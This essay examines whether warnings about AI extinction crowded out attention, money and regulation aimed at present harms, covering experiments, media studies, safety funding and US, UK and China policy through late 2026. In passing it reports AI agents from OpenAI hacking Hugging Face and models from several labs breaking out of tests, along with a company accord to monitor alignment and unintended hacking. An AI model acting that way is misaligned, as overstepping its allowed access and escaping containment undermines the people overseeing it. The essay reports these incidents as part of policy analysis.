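Displacement isn't always a mistake, either. The cost *c* in the earlier inequality includes the good that the money would have done elsewhere. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and thinks research could lower it should accept a lot of displacement, while someone who thinks the risk is imaginary will regret the spending even if it displaces nothing.

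### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

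Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about catastrophe should have given immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did.

They mostly gave slightly higher ones:

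| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Just short (P = 0.051) |
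| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

The only hint of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment didn't reproduce. Based on the third experiment's figures, the headlines probably lowered the perceived likelihood or impact of immediate harms by less than about 0.2 points out of ten, if at all. That is fairly good evidence against a large immediate effect.

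Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, but this is less well supported. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely, but rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. Anyone really picturing the end of humanity should have rated its impact far higher than that of biased software, so perhaps few participants were picturing it.

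Showing people five headlines in one sitting also can't reveal the effects of years of coverage. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a government has to set priorities. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is suitably cautious, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A 2023 experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström cites, similarly found that people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics.

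*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. These are also areas where resources are more likely to run out.

### What the news covers

Interest in present harms grew after the warnings of spring 2023. Häggström thinks an analysis of the following months points "quite clearly" to a substantial net gain for AI ethics. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose, although those for lethal autonomous weapons fell. On Twitter, several people who dismiss the fear of extinction, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained followers faster than before.

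General excitement about AI could have caused all of this. After an adjustment meant to account for that, the effect of extinction talk on most subjects was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3, and searches for copyright fell by about as much. But people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the method assumes that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search.

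Talk of extinction is unlikely to have crowded other AI problems out of the news, because it gets a small share of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that mentioned some harm from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 51 percent covered societal risks, such as job losses and election deception, and 33 percent covered legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Only 7 percent covered existential risks.

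Talk of extinction could still have crowded out a smaller subject, such as environmental harm, which appeared in under 2 percent of the articles, about a quarter as many as extinction did. The figures combine the whole period, so they can't show whether coverage of one subject grew as another shrank. The language model that sorted the articles also often gave them different labels than the human coders did.

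Some outlets that focus on extinction do give less coverage to certain other AI harms, as they would if one displaced the other. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that when right-wing American outlets wrote about unsafe AI, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-wing outlets concentrated on systems that don't work properly. The right-wing outlets covered economic and environmental harms in 26 percent of their articles, compared with 37 percent for the left-wing outlets. Politics probably explains this better than a shortage of space. The right-wing outlets covered discrimination more than any others did, largely because they thought chatbots were biased against conservatives.

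*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the language of warning became much more common in media coverage of AI after ChatGPT's release, and that more articles referred to "AI risks" without saying which ones. Such vague warnings are little use to people worried about either biased hiring tools or a rogue superintelligence.

### What politicians discuss

American state governments have barely discussed extinction in their work on AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Sixty-one percent discussed discrimination and toxic content. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, which appears in 48 percent of the research literature used for comparison. The committees also discussed AI's benefits in much more depth than its risks, and most treated its spread as unavoidable. Enthusiasm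 for AI is therefore more likely than fear of extinction to have drawn their attention away from present harms.

The pattern is similar in national parliaments. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches given in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Politicians talked more and more about AI's effects on work, though even in 2026 fewer than 1 percent of speeches mentioned them. Extinction warnings became much more prominent over the same period, so they can't have driven jobs off the agenda, though politicians might have discussed jobs even more without them. Of the responses politicians proposed to AI's effects on work, 55 percent were to invest in AI or speed up its adoption, and only 2 percent were to compensate workers who lose out.

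The clearest case of displacement is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. Time on such an agenda is limited, so giving more to one subject leaves less for the others. The organizers replied that other international bodies were already working on present harms and that a summit should deal with dangers no country can handle alone. Their reply is reasonable as long as those other bodies do the work.

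In Congress, worries about extinction come up alongside worries about other AI problems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which members expressed existential fears but also asked about AI-generated pornography and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. After the warnings that September, Common Dreams quoted the journalist Eric Michael Garcia, who was "aghast" at "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy and employment. If Congress is neglecting privacy, work on preventing extinction doesn't seem to be the reason.

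Who gets invited to speak may matter more than which danger they discuss. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) reports that most participants in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight represented the technology industry. A hearing on bias with the same witnesses might not have served the victims of bias any better.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction talk, once thought it would distract both the public and the coalitions that lobby for policy from present harms. He now says he was wrong about both. He thinks that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have often helped each other, starting with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, even though they seldom work together. That order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of more powerful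 models.

### How much money goes to AI safety?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders as of November 1. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019.

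| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
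| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough. Some funders on the list fund others on it, and Coefficient's billion covers all catastrophic risks, including some that don't involve AI. But the list leaves out government budgets and what labs spend on their own safety teams. Governments and companies sometimes fund work jointly. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders.

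This is very little compared with the money in the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had more than $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July 2026, so all the philanthropy on the list equals about a week of their revenue. Even in 2023, investors put more than 13 times as much into generative AI as these donors expect to spend in 2026.

Funding for AI safety is large compared with the grants that groups working on present harms receive. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. FAR.AI, a safety organization, raised more than twenty times as much in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). These are only two organizations, and universities and public agencies also pay for research on fairness, but the gap helps explain the resentment over funding.

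### Where did the money come from?

A funding gap between two fields doesn't show that one lost money to the other. The Ford Foundation's previous large grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so Ford's yearly support roughly quadrupled just after the most prominent warnings about extinction. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away $33 million in all of 2023.

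Talk of extinction is more likely to take attention and money from other causes that the same donors support than from other AI problems. Coefficient funds about a dozen causes, and its 2026 budget for catastrophic risks is about as large as its total giving in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* calculates that 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million in recommended grants went to AI and 7 percent to biological risks. If fear of AI has displaced anything, it may be work on pandemics, which could also kill a great many people.

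Coefficient's spending on AI can also raise money for other causes. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it now normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in its own policy advice. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, though the value of the shares is uncertain.

It is hard to link particular grants to particular warnings. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 is an easy case because Musk had issued the warnings himself. Donors now expect to spend $10 million every two days.

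The warnings of 2023 had a less obvious effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose from $33 million that year to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025. In July 2026 an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had cared about AI safety for a long time.

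The surge in 2026 therefore comes mostly from people who already believed in the cause and are now giving more. Warnings may have encouraged them, but so may the speed of AI progress. Close timing doesn't show that a warning led to funding. Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organizations, on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but it almost certainly began designing the program before he resigned.

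### A few worried donors

Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 total and should supply a little over half in 2026. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grants, and Tallinn provides the other $34 million. If either lost his fortune or changed his mind, many researchers could lose their jobs.

Such funding is hard to predict even when it grows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Its organizers admitted the process had caused confusion and delays. In October the fund publicly withdrew one recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Donors are entitled to do that, but a researcher who depends on two or three of them has good reason to be careful about disagreeing with them in public.

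The donors' beliefs also affect what gets funded. Tallinn takes extinction seriously, and his priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both think most ordinary safety research is nearly useless, are among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Their judgment could correct the field's habit of funding whatever is fashionable, or it could deprive useful work of money because they believe only a ban will help. But worried donors don't necessarily fund alarmist work. The organizers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund don't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

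The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so research that persuaded governments to stop OpenAI from training new models would make the foundation poorer. As of November it hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants, which makes it hard to judge whether this financial interest affects what it funds.

Two examples of funding don't suggest that fear of extinction has led donors to favor the most speculative work, though they don't settle the matter. One fund for research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people, awarded $132,000 in its first round, to eight of more than 100 applicants. Coefficient is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood has worked on present harms too, helping to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face.

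Complacency looks like the larger danger if the risk is anywhere near AI researchers' estimates. A week of two companies' revenue isn't much to spend on preventing a 5 percent chance of extinction. Still, more money would help only if somebody could use it well. Project Tailwind offers new organizations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which suggests that Coefficient now needs capable founders more than it needs money.

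### Is the field too narrow?

Critics quoted in *Big bang, low bar* accuse people who fear AI of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". They have a point about problems such as the low pay of workers who label training data and the concentration of wealth in a few companies, because a researcher could solve alignment completely without fixing either.

The usual reply is that many methods serve both fields. Häggström notes that the two have become especially hard to separate in work on large language models. A tool that reveals why a model recommended rejecting a job applicant might also reveal that a model is hiding its intentions. Outside auditors with access to a lab's systems could check for both bias and dangerous capabilities. Budgets overlap too, since the OpenAI Foundation's program on AI resilience covers AI's effects on young people.

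This reply works best for frontier labs' large models, and less well for the simpler systems behind many present harms. Police in the United States wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software matched her to a carjacking suspect. A treaty banning the training of superintelligence would not have helped her, and neither would most alignment research. Rules about when police may rely on such a match would have helped, but work on those rules needs its own funding because it would not prevent extinction, even if researchers in the two fields cooperate.

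## Has alarm about AI helped or hurt regulation?

Alarm about AI has probably helped regulation more than it has hurt it, but it has led to many more promises than binding rules. The warnings of 2023 helped persuade governments to set up bodies that test AI models, and Britain's now advises a prime minister who wants a global agreement. The United States turned against regulation in 2025, mostly because of a new president, competition with China and industry lobbying, and to a small extent because of the tone of the warnings.

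Amodei gives tone much more weight. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that it was already clear in 2023 and 2024 that "a backlash was inevitable" and that AI risk would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". If he is right, the loudest warnings made the danger harder to deal with.

### The letter, the sentence and the summit

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on March 22, 2023. The signers asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No lab paused because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. The signers also asked for regulators devoted to AI, tracking of powerful models and large clusters of chips, outside audits, and liability for harm. These requests were less dramatic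 and got far less attention. Versions of all of them later appeared in laws, executive orders or bills, though the letter may not have been the reason.

The Center for AI Safety followed with its one-sentence statement on May 30. It was blunter than the letter about the danger because it named extinction, but it was calm and proposed no policy, so the heads of rival labs could all sign it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on May 24, and on June 7 he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The plan may well have started in those private meetings, in which case the statement would have made it easier to announce.

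In July, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release and share what they learned about the risks. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the commitments as enacted by companies, since no law backed them. But the administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order, which President Biden signed that October. The order required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and about very large clusters of chips. This binding rule for frontier labs resembled the tracking that the letter's signers had asked for.

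The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to MeriTalk, the declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but took on no specific duties. The more durable result was the creation of British and American AI safety institutes to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Japan, Singapore and others soon set up their own.

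Governments might have regulated AI without these warnings. ChatGPT had made AI hard to ignore, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. But governments seem unlikely to have created institutes to test for catastrophic abilities if nobody had been warning about catastrophe, since AI hadn't yet caused one.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued if a developer broke these rules and its model then caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed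 it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a rule based on a model's size and cost, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

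Some opponents did react against talk of extinction. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms that AI was demonstrably causing. Her complaint gives some support to Amodei's view, but she was objecting to the bill's subject, and a more sober presentation wouldn't have satisfied her.

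Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a much milder law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but doesn't require an auditor or a shutdown switch. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Supporters of SB 1047 therefore lost a year and most of the bill's strength, but its defeat didn't stop California from regulating large developers.

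### The American turn of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June, though both institutes continued to operate.

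David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, repeatedly said that "doomer" predictions had failed. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture its regulators. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other donors had by then started Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favored light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Republicans in Congress also tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that measure from a budget bill.

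The summits had also changed by February 2026. According to MeriTalk, the declaration from that month's meeting in New Delhi emphasized "industry-led voluntary measures", which suited the Trump administration. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios went further at the meeting, where Common Dreams quotes him as saying "we totally reject global governance of AI".

### Was it a backlash against doomers?

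Warnings about AI provoked a backlash against "doomers" from some powerful people. In June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that described people who fear AI as a cult. His firm then fought SB 1047 and helped fund Leading the Future. It is much less clear whether the backlash changed American policy, or whether calmer warnings would have avoided it.

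Amodei himself supplies a rival explanation near the end of the same essay. There is "so much money to be made with AI", he writes, that even the simplest restraints have trouble getting through. Mowshowitz also blames business and political interests, along with the fading of a danger that hadn't yet done any damage. Each explanation implies something that researchers could look for:

| Main cause | What we should expect to see |
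|---|---|
| Sensational warnings | Cautious advocates escape attack, and starker warnings bring a stronger backlash |
| A change of government | Policy turns mainly where the government changes, and on many AI issues at once |
| Competition with China | Policy loosens as Chinese AI catches up |
| Company lobbying | Cheap rules pass and expensive ones fail, whatever the tone of the debate |
| No visible harm | Support for rules grows once AI does some damage |

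Anthropic's experience counts against the first explanation. Amodei says the company "cautiously advocated" for a judicious approach both when AI risk was popular and when it wasn't. If a careful tone protected companies from attack, Anthropic should have been among the best protected, yet Sacks made it his main target. Someone who agrees with Amodei could answer that by 2025 the loud voices had already discredited the careful ones. That is possible, but it would be easier to believe if Sacks had conceded that Anthropic's warnings were more reasonable than the others.

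The change of government explains more than alarm about AI does. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Those ideas were mostly about bias and equity. After the election, the administration targeted rules on bias as well as catastrophic risk, so it clearly didn't need doomers to provoke it.

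Kamala Harris would have won the election if about 115,000 voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had switched sides. She had announced the American safety institute herself, and would probably have kept Biden's order. Few of those voters were thinking about AI, so the reversal can't have been inevitable in 2023.

A change of government can't explain everything, though. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years later, it still hadn't introduced a bill to create those rules, and no British minister had campaigned against doomers. The delay seems more likely to come from a wish to attract investment and stay on good terms with Washington.

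Competition with China gave politicians a respectable argument against regulating AI, but the timing makes it a poor explanation for Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had promised to revoke the order more than a year earlier, and he did so on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was catching up. R1 can't have caused the revocation, though it may have influenced Vance's speech in Paris.

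The lobbying explanation fits California best. Newsom vetoed the bill that exposed companies to lawsuits and signed the one that mostly required them to publish documents. But Leading the Future's donors also wanted to block state laws, and the Senate voted that down 99 to 1. That vote doesn't support the polarization explanation either, since nearly every senator in both parties voted the same way. The Politico poll of September 2026 showed that voters weren't very polarized either, and Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the public worried more about AI's risks than policymakers did.

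Private records would help separate these causes, especially what legislators and their staff wrote to each other when they changed their minds. Amodei's explanation would be more plausible if they complained about posts predicting extinction, and lobbying would be more plausible if they mostly forwarded memos from companies in their districts. Researchers could also compare politicians who had heard many alarming messages with similar ones who had heard few. Without such work, the best evidence is what happened when AI began doing visible damage and the warnings became much louder.

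### Autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's post about AI killing everyone reached more people than any warning about AI from 2023, and the head of Anthropic was asking for a slowdown. If stark warnings cause a backlash, these should have caused a very large one.

In the initial backlash, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said AI companies could police themselves and argued that a moratorium would mean "we will lose our edge to China". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found neither party united behind a plan. Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to write the first draft of any rules.

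Johnson also said that he and Trump were summoning the heads of the AI companies to Washington. Two weeks later, on September 29, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it). The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they accepted:

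- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

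Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The accord does leave room for a law: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

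In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. They can both be right, since the accord covers the outside evaluators that Amodei had asked for in his first step, but none of its signatories agreed to slow down.

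The accord also gave Congress a reason to wait. On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board too much authority, wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted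 for it. Separate talks between the parties had also stalled, Everett and Gold reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

### The hotline with China

A few days before the accord, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as planning the next round for November. This was a real change for an administration that had rejected all global governance of AI seven months earlier.

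The AI communication channel that China and the US agreed to open after their summit was a small step. A hotline helps two governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but it doesn't make the accident less likely or slow AI development. Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

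Still, the agreement weakens one common argument against regulation. Johnson and Cruz both treat competition with China as a reason for Washington to limit regulation. If China's government is willing to discuss AI's risks, American politicians can at least find out whether it would accept limits on both countries. Amodei applauded the hotline in November for a similar reason, since coordination with China was the third step of his plan.

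### Anthropic's weak bill and its stronger rivals

The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress proposed much lighter oversight than the aviation-style regulator Amodei had asked for in June. Politico published the bill on October 16, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the reaction. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic soon admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

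Their complaint about the court test is strong. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent is very hard when nobody fully understands how a model will behave, and the proof may come too late. Anthropic might reply that a bill that involves a judge is more likely to pass, and Cruz had asked for a role for "independent judges". But a company that opens with a compromise leaves its allies less to bargain with.

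Proposals in Congress went further than Anthropic's position within two months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release.

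None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years, and that one safety group said their draft did too little about advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. By December, Trahan was sponsoring one of the three bills that leave stronger state laws in place.

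### Burnham's call

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He said nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these guardrails as a "Manchester Compact".

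Hackers who probably used AI tools had broken into Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. The attack may have made Burnham's call more urgent, but it didn't prompt his plan. He had already promised in September to seek a global AI agreement through the G20, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). His additions in November owed more to expert advice. He had just spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, and had received a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

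The attack had more effect on policy at home. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defenses and promised to pass a bill that makes essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's budget had also set aside another £500 million to test AI, strengthen cyber defense and protect public services. These measures are much more concrete than the compact, but they mainly protect Britain from people who use AI to attack it. Burnham has not proposed a law to restrain the companies that build AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles first.

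That order is risky because the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member. Unless Trump's officials change their minds about global governance, Burnham will have to choose between a compact vague enough for them to accept and one they won't sign.

### What is binding?

Very little of what governments announced in autumn 2026 binds AI companies:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Binding on AI companies? |
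|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers |
| White House accord | Signed in September | No |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September | No, it concerns the two governments |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | No |
| The three frontier AI bills | Proposed in Congress | Only if Congress passes them |
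| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | No |

Both laws in force predate the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation. Legislators wrote them when far fewer people were paying attention, and the AI Act began as a proposal about ordinary products such as hiring software. This doesn't mean the later warnings failed, because laws take time. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53.

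The White House also has more influence than the table suggests. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, said in September that the administration was already doing some of it informally. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing plan would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, although the president says that companies should police themselves.

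Companies may well obey, since few want to anger a president who can hurt them in other ways. But informal power is a poor substitute for law. The president can drop a demand whenever he likes or enforce it only against companies he dislikes, and outsiders can't easily tell what he asked for.

### What moved governments?

The incidents seem to have shaped what governments asked for. Mascellino notes that the accord's promise about hacking follows directly from disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had broken out of tests. Many proposals in Congress also deal with testing and incident reports, which are natural responses to accidents.

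The warnings probably determined when governments acted. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July and Meta disclosed an incident of its own in August, but the White House didn't call in the companies until September, a week after Coxon's resignation. If no one had been issuing warnings, the incidents might have interested only people who work in computer security. But the incidents also made it harder for Trump to go on calling the warnings a hoax.

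The public had favored action for years but got little. Most American voters saw the risk of extinction as a priority in 2023, but Congress passed no law on frontier models. Elections may give such opinions more force. The News International connects the accord with voters' worries ahead of the midterms, then five weeks away. The Democrats did well, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But AI was one of many issues in that election, so voters' other grievances may have contributed as much as their fear of AI to the stronger bills of December.

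Britain is the clearest case of alarm producing something useful, though it took three years. The warnings of 2023 encouraged Sunak to hold a summit and found an institute, which was later renamed and outlasted his government. By 2026 its experts knew enough about frontier models to tell Burnham, a prime minister from a different party, that the models' safeguards might not hold. He could get this advice from people who didn't work for an AI company because Sunak's government had been frightened enough to hire them.

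### Did measured or stark language do better?

Amodei's complaint does not distinguish between the danger people describe, the tone they use and the action they want. The one-sentence statement described the worst possible danger calmly and requested no specific action, and governments responded within days. The pause letter requested a great deal and didn't achieve its main goal, while SB 53 imposed modest requirements and became law. These cases suggest that people can speak very frankly about the danger without scaring politicians away, but usually fail when they ask companies to give up a lot.

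An ambitious law can be worth pursuing even if it is much less likely to pass than a modest one. As an invented example, one law has a 90 percent chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while another has only a 5 percent chance but would cut it by 5 points. On average, the first reduces the risk by 0.09 points and the second by 0.25. Someone who counts laws passed will always prefer the first. SB 53 counts as a victory by that measure, but it wouldn't stop any lab from training a dangerous model.

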